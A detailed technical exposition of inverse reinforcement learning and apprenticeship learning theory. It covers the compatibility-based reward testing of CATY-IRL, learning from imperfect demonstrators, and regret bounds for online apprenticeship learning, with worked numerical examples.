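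Lazzati and colleagues proved in 2024 that this structure does not help a learner recover the feasible set. Their example has one step, two actions and S equally likely starting states. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the first action earns θ in every state and the second earns nothing. If the expert always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in one state and the first in all the others, θ can be neither positive nor negative, so only θ = 0 is feasible.

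A single state therefore decides whether the set contains θ = 1, and the learner has to check almost every state. With a million states and an allowed failure probability of 5%, it must check about 950,000, even if it can ask the expert about any state.

Assuming that each action's features vary smoothly from state to state does not help, because in the example they don't vary at all. The learner lacks information about the expert. If it knows the expert's whole policy in advance, it can recover the set to accuracy ε in Õ(H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε²) episodes, however many states there are. Assuming that the expert chooses actions with similar features in neighbouring states also works. The learner can then ask about a grid of states and fill in the rest, although the grid may have to be very fine.

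### Scoring a reward by the expert's shortfall

In the million-state example, an expert with one exceptional state loses only 0.000001 on average under θ = 1, because it misses a reward of 1 in one starting state out of a million. The feasible set still excludes θ = 1, just as it would exclude a reward under which the expert's behaviour is terrible.

Lazzati and colleagues replace this yes-or-no condition with a number, the expert's shortfall from optimal under a candidate reward r:

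shortfall(r) = V*(r) − V^E(r).

The (non)compatibility of a reward r is V*(r) − V^E(r), where V*(r) is the largest expected total reward that any policy can achieve under r, and V^E(r) is the expected total reward that the expert achieves under r. A larger value means that r fits the expert's behavior worse. The feasible rewards are those with a value of zero.

In one illustration, an expert chooses once between a muffin, a cake and a soup. It slightly prefers the muffin to the cake and hates the soup, so it eats the muffin.

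| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's true reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly ahead of muffin | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Only soup is good | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly ahead of muffin, cake bad | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes the last three rewards without distinguishing between them. The shortfall distinguishes the second, which is nearly right, from the third, which has the preferences backwards. It does not distinguish the second from the fourth, because the expert only ever ate the muffin and its behaviour contains no evidence about how it ranks cake and soup.

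The shortfall depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the third reward by 200 lowers the shortfall from 2 to 0.01, although the preferences are still backwards. Candidates are therefore comparable only if they have the same scale. The ratio V^E(r)/V*(r) doesn't depend on scale, but it changes when a constant is added to the reward. Lazzati and colleagues show that no measure based only on these two returns can stay the same under both changes and still express how large the shortfall is.

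Using a third return, that of the worst possible policy, avoids this problem. Lindner and colleagues' normalised regret divides a policy's loss by the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies, which cancels both the scale and the constant. On that measure the third reward scores 1 at any scale, and the second scores 0.005. The learner can find the worst policy's return from the same exploration data by planning with the sign of the reward reversed. However, the division also magnifies estimation errors. For the third reward divided by 200, the gap is only 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in the estimated loss would make the result meaningless.

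### How CATY-IRL tests a reward

The shortfall turns inverse reinforcement learning into a classification problem. Someone supplies candidate rewards and a threshold, and the learner has to say for each candidate whether its shortfall is below the threshold. CATY-IRL (short for "compatibility for IRL") does this in four steps:

1. Explore the environment with a reward-free algorithm, without using the demonstrations.
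2. For a candidate reward r, plan with the exploration data to estimate the best achievable return, V*(r).
3. Add up r along each demonstration and average the totals to estimate the expert's return, V^E(r).
4. Subtract the second estimate from the first and compare the result with the threshold.

Only the first step requires interacting with the environment, so the learner can repeat the other three for any number of candidate rewards without collecting more data.

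Suppose a candidate reward gives 0.4 for the carrot and 1 for the treasure, the treasure path succeeds half the time, and the expert takes the carrot. The best return is 0.5 and the expert's is 0.4, so the shortfall is 0.1. If the learner estimates the success probability as 0.53, it calculates a shortfall of 0.13. A small error in estimating the environment causes a small error in the shortfall.

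The same is true of errors about the expert. The learner only needs to know how much reward the expert collects on average, not which actions it uses in each state. In the million-state example, the learner can miss the exceptional state and its estimate will be off by one millionth.

Lazzati and colleagues count an algorithm as successful if, with probability at least 1−δ, all its estimated shortfalls are within ε of the true ones. Because the estimates can be off by that much, the threshold for accepting a reward should be above zero. If the carrot is worth 0.5 and the treasure 1, the two paths tie and the reward is feasible, but with the estimate of 0.53 its shortfall comes out as 0.03, so a threshold of zero would reject it. If the algorithm succeeds, a threshold of ε accepts every feasible reward, and no accepted reward has a true shortfall above 2ε. Lowering the threshold reduces wrong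 acceptances but increases wrong rejections.

### What the test costs

The number of demonstrations needed depends on how many rewards the learner tests, but not on S. For one reward between 0 and 1, the total over an episode is between 0 and H, and Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of at most ε/2 after 2H²·ln(4/δ)/ε² demonstrations. With H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 880. For a list of 100 rewards, the allowed failure probability for each is 100 times smaller, which raises the number to about 1,800.

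The error in the expert's return is linear in the reward, so it is largest for a reward whose entries are all at the ends of their range. The proof can therefore cover every possible reward by covering these 2^{SAH} rewards, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to SAH. With 20 states and 4 actions, the learner needs about 112,000 demonstrations. Bounding the error at each step separately would remove a factor of H, because the proof would then have to cover only 2^{SA} rewards at a time.

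For exploration, CATY-IRL uses the reward-free algorithm of Ménard and co-authors in small environments and one by Wagenmaker and co-authors in linear MDPs. For a short list of m rewards it instead runs a standard single-reward algorithm once for each reward. The bounds, up to constants and logarithms, are:

| Setting | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward, S states | H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
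| Rewards linear in d features, S states | H³d·log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| A list of m rewards, S states | H²·log(m/δ)/ε² | H³SA·m·log(m/δ)/ε² |
| Linear MDP | H³d·log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

Running a separate exploration for each reward is worthwhile only while m·log(m/δ) is below S + log(1/δ). With 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 125 rewards. For longer lists, the learner could use the exploration routine of Li and colleagues, which RLE also uses. They proved that about H³SA/ε² episodes are enough for any list fixed in advance whose length is polynomial in the size of the problem, so the number of episodes grows with log m instead of m. As before, their result requires a very small ε.

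In a linear MDP, neither column depends on the number of states. With 10 steps and ε = 1, the bound for exploration is about 2.5 × 10⁸ episodes for a linear MDP with 50 features, and 4 × 10¹⁵ for an environment with a million states, 4 actions and no linear structure.

However, the linear bound omits a lower-order term, which the proof gives as H⁶d^{9/2}/ε. This term is about 4 × 10¹³ in the example, and it exceeds the linear bound unless ε is below about 0.000006. An older algorithm by Wang and co-authors may therefore be the better choice at ordinary accuracies. Lazzati and colleagues derive a bound of H⁶d³/ε² for it when the learner knows the expert's policy, or about 10¹¹ episodes, and its exploration data would work equally well for the test. They ran no experiments with CATY-IRL.

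### The lower bound, and why reward-free exploration shares it

CATY-IRL ignores the demonstrations while it explores, which looks wasteful. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in the worst case it isn't. If the learner must be able to test every reward, any algorithm needs

Ω(H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε²)

exploration episodes in some environment, where Ω marks a lower bound on growth. This matches what CATY-IRL needs, up to logarithms.

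In the part of the proof that gives the log(1/δ) term, the agent can wait at the start for any number of steps and then walk down a tree of known moves to one of about S leaves. Every action at a leaf leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except that one action, at one leaf and one time, may be slightly more likely to lead to the good state. The good state gives a reward at each remaining step, so raising its probability by about ε/H adds about ε to the total reward. Detecting this difference takes on the order of H²/ε² tries, and there are on the order of HSA combinations of time, leaf and action to check.

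The expert moves to a separate state and stays there, so the learner could know its behaviour perfectly and still learn nothing about the tree. The expert's return is then known exactly, and the only unknown part of the shortfall is V*(r), which depends on whether the better action exists.

Reward-free exploration has the same lower bound for the same reason. A learner that must find a good policy for any reward must also find the better action, so the same environments are hard for it. The extra factor of S comes from rewards chosen after exploration, as in the hard example of Jin and colleagues. The bound has one more factor of H than theirs because transitions can change from step to step. The algorithm of Ménard and co-authors achieves this bound, so it is optimal for both problems up to logarithmic factors. Lazzati and colleagues do not prove a lower bound for linear MDPs, but they conjecture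 that the d² factor is unavoidable there.

They also propose a general problem called objective-free exploration, in which the learner explores knowing only a class of possible tasks and must collect data that will let it solve any of them later. Reward-free exploration is enough when the class contains ordinary reinforcement learning and reward testing. They suggest two other tasks the class could include. One is imitating an expert from its states alone. The other is matching performance, where the learner receives a reward and a target return and must find a policy whose return is as close to the target as possible.

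They leave open how much exploration is needed to match performance, but a short argument suggests that reward-free exploration is enough. For a fixed reward, mixing policies can achieve any return between the worst policy's and the best policy's, so the achievable returns form an interval. Suitable exploration data give every policy's return to within ε, so the ends of the estimated interval are off by at most ε. The achievable return closest to the target is then also off by at most ε, and running the chosen policy in the true environment adds at most another ε.

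### What a passing reward does not tell

A yes or no for each reward does not reveal which one is the expert's. Optimising a reward just because it passes is also risky. The fourth reward in the food table has a shortfall of only 0.01, but an agent that optimises it eats the soup, which is worth −1 to the expert, instead of the muffin, which is worth 1.

Lowering the threshold or collecting more data doesn't remove this risk, because the zero reward passes at any threshold and makes every policy optimal. Lazzati and colleagues also consider requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one. This doesn't work either, because learning algorithms usually find a policy that is only nearly optimal, and a very different policy may be nearly as good under the learned reward. They prove that even with perfect knowledge of the environment and the expert's policy, a learner cannot always find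 one reward that gives every policy nearly the same value as the expert's reward does. If some policy visits only states the expert never enters, its true return could be anything from 0 to H, so any single guess can be off by H/2.

A reward is safe to optimise if every nearly optimal policy under it has visitation probabilities close to the expert's. If these probabilities differ by at most ε in total, and rewards are between −1 and 1, the policy's return is within ε of the expert's under any reward, including the true one. But a reward that meets this condition only helps the learner copy the expert in the same environment.

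The feasible set has the same limits, because its guarantees pair rewards built from the same V and A, and the learner does not know which V and A are the expert's. CATY-IRL lacks the feasible set's formula for producing candidate rewards, so someone has to supply them.

The test is most useful when there are candidate rewards to check, such as one an engineer wrote by hand, or when there is evidence from several environments. A reward of 1 for both the carrot and the treasure fits an expert who takes the carrot when the treasure path succeeds half the time. If the same expert switches to the treasure once the path succeeds nine times in ten, it earns 0.9 under this reward when it could have earned 1, a shortfall of 0.1. Lazzati and colleagues suggested in 2025 looking for rewards whose largest shortfall across all the environments is small.

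### Experts who make mistakes

Their 2025 paper also extends the test to imperfect experts. It assumes that the expert's shortfall under its true reward lies between two known numbers, L and U, and scores each candidate reward by how far the expert's shortfall under that candidate is from this interval. Take the candidate that gives 0.4 for the carrot and 1 for the treasure, under which the expert's shortfall is 0.1. If L is 0 and U is 0.2, the candidate scores 0. If L is 0.3 and U is 0.5, it scores 0.2, because the expert's true shortfall is at least 0.3. A positive L also rules out the zero reward, under which every expert's shortfall is 0.

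An error in the estimated shortfall changes the score by at most that amount. CATY-IRL therefore needs no more demonstrations or exploration for an imperfect expert than for a perfect one, whatever L and U are. But the learner must know L and U, which are meaningful only once the scale of the true reward is fixed.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that recovering the whole feasible set of an imperfect expert in a linear MDP still takes S expert samples, but this result applies only if the required accuracy becomes finer as S grows. In the example with two actions, let L be 0 and U be 0.1. If the expert always takes the first action, the feasible θ run from −0.1 to 1. If there is one exceptional state among a million, they run from −0.1000001 to 1. A learner that tolerates an error of 0.01 doesn't need to distinguish these sets.

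When L is 0 and U is positive, accurate shortfall estimates are enough to recover the set approximately. Suppose every estimated shortfall is within ε of the true one. A reward in the true set then has an estimated shortfall of at most U + ε. Shortfalls scale with the reward, so multiplying the reward by U/(U + ε) brings its estimated shortfall down to at most U and puts the scaled reward in the estimated set. The same argument shows that every reward in the estimated set is close to one in the true set. With U = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the original and scaled rewards differ by about 9%. The argument fails when U is 0, because the multiplier is then 0. The trouble with large state spaces therefore comes from requiring the expert to be exactly optimal.

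### Testing with data someone else collected

If the learner cannot explore, it may have to estimate the transitions from data that another policy collected. Some shortfalls then remain unknown however much data there is. For example, if nobody in the data takes the treasure path, the learner cannot tell how often that path succeeds. The reward of 0.4 for the carrot and 1 for the treasure could then have a shortfall anywhere from 0, if the path never succeeds, to 0.6, if it always does.

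Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute the largest and smallest shortfall for each reward over all transition models consistent with the data. Their offline algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, plans twice, once assuming that each untried action leads to the best possible next state and once assuming that it leads to the worst. If a reward passes even with the larger shortfall, it is compatible wherever the untried actions lead. If it passes only with the smaller one, the data are not enough to tell whether it is compatible.

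Every reward that passes with the larger shortfall is truly compatible, and every truly compatible reward passes with the smaller one. (The paper prints these inclusions in reverse for a threshold of zero.) The set of rewards that pass with the larger shortfall can be very narrow. If the threshold is zero and all the data come from an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, a reward passes only if the expert's action earns the highest immediate reward in every state the expert visits. A positive threshold lets other rewards pass but allows a worse fit.

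To test every reward, the algorithm needs about H⁴(S + log(1/δ))/(ε²·d_min) episodes from the other policy, where d_min is the smallest non-zero visitation probability of that policy, so an action that the policy takes once in 10,000 episodes can multiply the bound by 10,000. The bound holds only for environments with few enough states to list, because the definition of the two extremes depends on which states and actions the data cover.

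### Several imperfect demonstrators

An interval for one imperfect expert leaves many rewards possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators. Each has a declared maximum shortfall, and a reward is feasible if no demonstrator exceeds its maximum under that reward. To fix the scale, the entries of the reward must be non-negative and sum to 1, which also excludes the zero reward. Earlier work by Poiani and co-authors used imperfect demonstrators to narrow the feasible set, but assumed that one demonstrator was optimal.

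All the conditions on the reward are linear, so an ordinary linear program can search the set of rewards that satisfy them. A demonstrator stays within its ceiling exactly when some function v meets two conditions. For every state s and action a, v(s) must be at least r(s,a) plus the discounted expected v of the next state. The starting value of v can exceed the demonstrator's return by at most the ceiling.

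Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's ceiling is below the share of time it spends on state-action pairs the others haven't covered, divided by the number of pairs they have covered. For example, if the others have covered 50 pairs and the new demonstrator spends 20% of its time on other pairs, a ceiling below 0.004 guarantees that the set shrinks.

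Kim and colleagues measure how well the set identifies the true reward by the largest loss that the truly optimal policy has under any reward remaining in the set. They bound this loss in two ways, the first of which uses mixtures of demonstrators. If some mixture's visitation frequencies differ from the optimal policy's by 0.05 in total, and the average ceiling in the mixture is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.07. No single demonstrator has to act like the optimal policy, but the demonstrators in the mixture must on average be nearly as good, because a mixture this close to the optimal policy earns nearly the same reward.

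The second bound doesn't require any demonstrator or mixture to be close to optimal. Suppose the aim is to exclude every reward under which the optimal policy loses more than 0.1. For each such bad reward, there must be a demonstrator whose shortfall is within 0.1 of its ceiling under some reward that makes the optimal policy optimal. That demonstrator must also trail the optimal policy by more under the bad reward than under the other one. Its shortfall under the bad reward is then the optimal policy's loss, which is over 0.1, plus its gap to the optimal policy, which is over its ceiling minus 0.1. The sum exceeds the ceiling, so the bad reward is excluded. Finitely many demonstrators can be enough to exclude all the bad rewards, but checking the condition requires knowing the optimal policy.

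Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which the first bound is as small as they like, while two standard methods keep returning rewards whose optimal policies lose a fixed amount. One is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, adapted to demonstrators of different skill, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. Their method did better than the baselines in a gridworld and in fine-tuning a language model.

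Some rewards in the set aren't useful, even though the optimal policy has a small loss under them. A constant reward always belongs to the set because every policy is optimal under it, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer one policy over another. Kim and colleagues therefore add criteria for choosing one reward.

The two bounds also assume that the demonstrators' visitation frequencies are known exactly, so they don't account for the exploration and sampling needed to estimate them. In an unknown environment, a learner could use CATY-IRL's exploration data to check a candidate reward against each ceiling in turn. The ceilings would have to come from another source, and if a demonstrator performs worse than its declared ceiling allows, the set may exclude the true reward.

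## Regret in online apprenticeship learning

In apprenticeship learning, the learner has to act as well as the expert but does not need to recover the reward. It only has to keep the imitation gap small, which is its largest shortfall relative to the expert over a class of possible rewards. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) also requires the learner to perform well while it is still learning. This matters for a self-driving car that practises on real roads, because it can do damage from its first trip, even if nobody can write down a function that measures the damage. RLE and CATY-IRL don't account for performance during learning, since they explore without regard to how the expert behaves and are judged only on the error of their final answer.

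### What the regret measures

Shani and colleagues use costs instead of rewards. Every action has an unknown cost c_h(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the learner wants a low total. A cost of c is the same thing as a reward of 1 − c. The learner first receives N demonstrations and then runs K episodes with policies π_1, …, π_K, without ever observing a cost. Its apprenticeship regret is

Reg(K) = max over c of Σ_k ( V^{π_k}(c) − V^E(c) ),

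where V^π(c) is the total cost that a policy π expects under c, and V^E(c) is the expert's. The expert takes the place of the best possible policy in ordinary regret, which is undefined without a known cost.

Suppose the expert always takes the path to the carrot, episodes have three steps, and the learner takes the treasure path in 100 of its first 1,000 episodes. The worst cost function assigns a cost of 1 to every step on the treasure path and 0 to every step on the carrot path. The regret is 300, one for each step the learner took that the expert never takes.

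The maximum is outside the sum, so the same cost function applies to all K episodes. Suppose the expert flips a coin between the two paths and the learner alternates between them. Over an even number of episodes, the learner's total cost equals the expert's expected total cost under any one cost function, so its regret is zero. If the cost function could change with every episode, it could always assign the higher cost to the path the learner was about to take, and the learner's regret would grow by 0.5 per step in every episode.

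The version with one cost function is the more natural one, because the expert has one fixed goal. The stricter version can probably be solved too. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) studies learners whose losses change arbitrarily between episodes, and its regret bound also covers the largest of several losses in each episode. If those losses are a finite list of candidate costs, each with the expert's total subtracted, this is nearly the stricter problem.

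Since the cost function does not change, the regret depends only on the average of the learner's visitation probabilities over the K episodes. When any cost between 0 and 1 is allowed, the worst cost function equals 1 wherever this average exceeds the expert's visitation probability and 0 everywhere else. The learner therefore has zero regret only if it matches the expert's visitation probabilities on average. Doing better than the expert cannot make the regret negative, because the class also includes the cost function that is zero everywhere. Shani and colleagues prove that the smallest worst-case shortfall any policy can achieve is zero, so comparing the learner with the expert is the same as comparing it with the best solution to the problem.

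With a smaller class of rewards, a learner may be able to beat the expert under every reward in the class. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted average of known features and that the learner knows whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. Under these assumptions, a learner that drives a car could beat the expert under every reward by having fewer collisions and staying in its lane more.

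### A game between a policy and a cost

The problem is a two-player game. One player chooses a policy to minimize the shortfall relative to the expert, and the other chooses a cost function to maximize it. Both players are update rules inside the learner, and the cost player's updates penalize the policy's remaining differences from the expert.

Earlier methods let one player respond perfectly to the other. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) begins each round by finding the reward under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin. A reinforcement learning algorithm then computes the optimal policy for that reward and adds it to the collection. The method stops when the margin is small and returns a mixture of the collected policies. The agent picks one of them at random at the start of each episode and follows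 it to the end.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL, keeps a weight for each of k features. After each round it shifts weight towards the features on which the learner lags behind the expert, then computes the optimal policy for the new weights. This reduces the number of rounds from order k·ln k to order ln k, but with 64 features their bound still requires about 17,000 rounds to come within 10% of the largest possible total reward. Each round involves solving a complete planning problem, as *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) notes in describing MWAL as one case of a more general scheme.

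If the environment is known, these rounds require only computation. In an unknown environment, the learner would have to solve a new reinforcement learning problem by trial and error in every round.

Shani and colleagues instead update both players slightly after every episode. Each player uses a no-regret algorithm, whose total over K rounds falls short of that of the best single choice in hindsight by at most an amount that grows like √K, whatever the other player does. The gap per round therefore goes to zero. When both players have this property, their average choices approach a solution of the game.

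### One episode of the algorithm

Online Apprenticeship Learning, or OAL, repeats these steps for k = 1, …, K:

1. Run the policy π_k for one episode and record the transitions.
2. Compute the visitation probabilities d̂_k of π_k under the estimated transition model P̂.
3. Evaluate π_k under the current cost, working backwards from the last step with V_{H+1} = 0: Q_h(s,a) = max( 0, c_h(s,a) − b_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P̂_h(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s') ) and V_h(s) = Σ_a π_{k,h}(a|s) Q_h(s,a).
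4. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(−t_π·Q_h(s,a)), and rescale so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1.
5. Add t_c·(d̂_k − d̂^E) to the cost of each state, action and step, where d̂^E is the frequency of that combination in the demonstrations. Cut the result off at 0 and 1.
6. Add the new transitions to the counts and update P̂.

In the third step, b is the optimism bonus. The learner subtracts it from the estimated cost so that rarely tried actions have a low estimate. The bonus is √(4H²S·log(3H²SAK/δ')/n), where n is the number of tries and δ' is a third of the failure probability.

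The fifth step raises the cost of whatever the learner does more often than the expert and lowers the cost of whatever it does less often. (The paper's appendix gives this update with a minus sign, which would reward the learner for departing from the expert, but the algorithm in the main text is correct.) If the learner takes the treasure path 30% of the time and the expert never does, the update raises the cost of that path and lowers the cost of the carrot path after every episode. The policy then shifts towards the carrot, and once it matches the expert, the costs stop changing.

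The final costs are weak evidence of what the expert wants, because they reflect the learner's past mistakes. A treasure path that ends up with a cost of 1 may lead to something the expert likes a lot.

The step sizes are t_π = √(2·log A/(H²K)) for the policy and t_c = √(SA/(2K)) for the cost. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, t_c is about 0.003. If the learner takes an action 50 percentage points more often than the expert, that action's cost rises from 0 to 1 in about 630 episodes. The policy changes much more slowly, because t_π is only about 0.00012. If one of two actions keeps costing 1 more than the other, their probabilities take about 39,000 episodes to go from 50:50 to 99:1.

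The bonus is too large to use as printed. In this example, with δ = 0.05, it stays above 1 until the learner has tried an action about 106,000 times in the same state at the same step. The cost of a single step is at most 1, so until then step 3 sets every estimate to zero, and step 4 changes nothing because all actions look equally good. If the learner starts by acting at random, its policy can't change for at least the first 210,000 episodes. Shani and colleagues found lower regret with bonuses than without them in a small test environment, but those runs had only 10,000 episodes. The printed bonus would have prevented any policy change in those runs, so the code must use a smaller one.

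Avoiding a full planning problem in every round also saves little computation in an environment small enough for a table, because step 3 and finding the best policy for the current cost each take one backward pass through the estimated model. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) plans in every episode, using the most favourable transition model that fits the data, and the paper bounds the same kind of regret. Gradual updates are mainly useful when planning takes a lot of computation, as it does when a neural network represents the policy.

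### Where the regret comes from

The proof of the regret bound splits the total into three parts. Write c·d for the expected total cost of visitation probabilities d under c, d_k for the true visitation probabilities of π_k, and d^E for the expert's. The cost player's no-regret property means that for every fixed c,

Σ_k c·(d_k − d̂^E) ≤ Σ_k c_k·(d_k − d̂^E) + Reg_cost.

The policy player does almost as well as any fixed policy against the costs c_1, …, c_K. The expert's policy is one of those, so

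Σ_k c_k·d_k ≤ Σ_k c_k·d^E + Reg_policy.

Substituting this into the first inequality leaves Σ_k c_k·(d^E − d̂^E) on the right, which is the difference between the expert and its own demonstrations. If e is the largest such difference under any cost, this sum is at most K·e. Replacing d̂^E with d^E on the left adds at most another K·e. Altogether,

Reg(K) ≤ Reg_policy + Reg_cost + 2K·e.

This argument uses the expert only as a policy that the learner could have followed. The expert need not be optimal for any cost, so the bound also holds for a mediocre expert, though it then guarantees only mediocre performance.

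The policy player faces a fixed environment whose costs change after every episode. Most of the analysis for this setting comes from *Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Efroni, Shani and colleagues, 2020) and earlier work by Cai and co-authors. The main lemma in the 2020 paper writes the difference in total cost between π_k and a fixed comparison policy as a sum over states, weighted by how often the comparison policy visits each state. These weights don't change between episodes, so it is enough for the multiplicative update to have low regret in each state separately. Summed over the H steps, this part of the regret is at most H²√(2K·log A), or about 0.12 per episode in the example.

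Errors in the transition model cost much more. The bonus is large enough that the learner never overestimates the cost of its policies, apart from a small failure probability. Its loss from misjudging the environment is therefore at most about twice the bonuses it collects along the way. Each bonus is of order H√(S/n), and adding the bonuses up over K episodes, as in the proof for AceIRL Greedy, gives

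Reg_policy = Õ(H²S√(AK)).

The factor √S in the bonus, like the extra S in AceIRL's corrected bound, comes from covering every possible V. According to Efroni and colleagues, no algorithm can have regret below order √(H³SAK), even when it observes an ordinary reward. OAL's bound exceeds this lower bound by a factor of √(HS), which is 10 in the example.

The learner benefits from setting the costs itself, because it then knows the cost of every action, including those it did not take. Efroni and colleagues also analyse a learner that observes only the changing costs of its own actions, and give it a regret bound of Õ(H²S√A·K^{2/3}). With a million episodes in the example, this bound is about 14 per episode, more than the largest possible total cost of 10.

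The costs also change gradually, by at most 0.003 per episode in the example, so the learner could predict the next cost function almost exactly from the current one. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) describes algorithms that use a prediction of the next loss in their policy update. Such predictions might reduce the part of OAL's regret that comes from changing costs, but that part is only about 0.12 per episode.

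**The cost player** takes ordinary gradient steps, separately for each state, action and time step. These updates contribute at most HSA/t_c + 2·t_c·HK to the regret, which the chosen step size reduces to 2H√(2SAK), or 0.13 per episode in the example. The cost player also uses the estimated visitation probabilities d̂_k instead of the true ones, which adds another Õ(H²S√(AK)) to the bound.

This second source of regret looks avoidable, because the cost player could compare the demonstrations with the episode the learner actually ran, as Li, Zhou and Zhang's learner does. A single episode gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of d_k, and the noise adds up to only about H√(SAK) over K episodes. The overall bound would have the same form, because errors in the model would still add to the policy player's regret.

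**The demonstrations.** The error e is the one CATY-IRL makes about the expert's return when it has to test every possible reward, and the same argument shows that it is of order H√(SAH/N). Multiplying by K gives the last part of the bound. Shani and colleagues' theorem is the sum of the three parts:

Reg(K) = Õ( √(H⁴S²AK) + √(H³SAK²/N) ).

### The bound in numbers

The bound in the theorem has one term for learning about the environment and one for the limited number of demonstrations. With H = 10, S = 10, A = 2, a million episodes and 10,000 demonstrations, each term is about 1.4 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each term therefore adds about 1.4 per episode, where the largest possible cost is 10.

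The table gives the sum of the two terms per episode.

| Learning episodes K | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 million | 5.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 million | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 million | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

With 1,000 demonstrations, going from 10 million to 100 million episodes hardly changes anything. The two terms are equal when N = K/(HS), which here means one demonstration per 100 learning episodes. With fewer demonstrations, the demonstration term is larger.

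The demonstration term grows in proportion to K. In ordinary reinforcement learning, linear regret means that the algorithm has failed to learn, but here it comes from the limited information that the demonstrations give about the expert. Suppose the expert takes the carrot path 60% of the time, but does so in seven of ten demonstrations. A learner that reproduces the demonstrations takes the carrot path 70% of the time. It is off by 0.1 at every step of every episode, and only more demonstrations, not more exploration, would correct the error.

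This error depends partly on the algorithm, although Shani and colleagues describe it as independent. Some of it comes from randomness in the environment, and a learner that knows the environment can remove that part. Suppose path A leads to the treasure half the time and path B does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, the agent reaches a dead end. It stays wherever it lands for the other nine steps of the episode. The expert always takes A and happens to reach the treasure in seven of ten demonstrations.

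A learner that matches visit frequencies chooses B over A. A agrees with the demonstrations at the first step and differs by 0.2 at each of the nine others, for a total of 1.8, while B differs by 1 at the first step and agrees at all the others. Compared with what the expert really does, B is off by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 in every episode. This is not unusual, since the expert has about a 17% chance of reaching the treasure in at least seven of ten episodes.

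A learner that copied the action it saw in all ten demonstrations would have had no regret. A matching learner would also have had no regret if it had calculated the expert's visit frequencies from that action and an accurate transition model instead of counting visits. The method in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, estimates these frequencies in roughly this way in states that the demonstrations cover, so it needs fewer demonstrations.

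The demonstration term is also somewhat larger than plain counting requires. Bounding the error at each step separately, as for CATY-IRL, removes a factor of H inside the square root. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the factor A also disappears (supplementary material to the paper by Xu and colleagues). In the example with 10,000 demonstrations, the term falls from 1.4 per episode to 0.45 with the first change and to 0.32 with both.

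### From regret to a policy

As with ordinary regret, the bound becomes a guarantee for a policy if the agent picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode. The agent's worst-case shortfall against the expert is then exactly Reg(K)/K. In the example, a shortfall of at most 1 is guaranteed if each term of the bound is at most 0.5 per episode, which takes 8 million learning episodes and 80,000 demonstrations.

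The mixture is inconvenient to store because it consists of millions of tables. The learner can replace it with a single policy by averaging the estimated visitation probabilities d̂_k and converting the average into a policy, as AceIRL does with the solution of its convex program. This policy has the same visitation probabilities as the mixture, up to the error in the estimated model.

This guarantee does not cover the last policy the learner used. For example, if an expert chooses between two paths by flipping a coin, the learner can match the expert by alternating between the paths. Each of the learner's policies then differs from the expert in half of all cases, and only their average matches the expert.

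Drawing one policy and keeping it is riskier than drawing a new one for each episode, because the learner may happen to draw a bad one. The supplementary material handles this case with Markov's inequality, according to which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. A shortfall is non-negative if the expert is optimal for the true reward. The required number of episodes then becomes

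K = Õ(H⁴S²A/(ε²δ²)),

so a failure probability of 5% multiplies it by 400. The same inequality requires a factor of 1/δ² in the number of demonstrations, which the supplement leaves out. Its figure of H²S/ε² demonstrations is right for the mixture, when the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

A learner could instead explore without a reward, using the method of Ménard and co-authors, before starting to imitate. It loses up to H in each of the H³S²A/ε² exploration episodes and about ε in every later one, so with the best choice of ε its regret grows like K^{2/3}, compared with √K for OAL. In the example, this is about 2.4 per episode after a million episodes, compared with OAL's 1.4, and 0.5 after 100 million, compared with 0.14. These figures leave out the constants and the demonstration term.

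Later methods improve on OAL's rates, and the one by Xu and colleagues also needs fewer learning episodes, by a factor of H. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an error of order 1/K + 1/N, but for an objective that penalises large costs and policies far from a reference policy, so a small error there is not the same as a small apprenticeship regret.

### Experiments with simulated robots

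Shani and colleagues also built a version of OAL that uses a neural network as the policy, for environments too large for a table. They tested it on MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include making a two-legged walker or a humanoid move forward. They gave the learner 10 demonstrations in each task and averaged the results over five random seeds.

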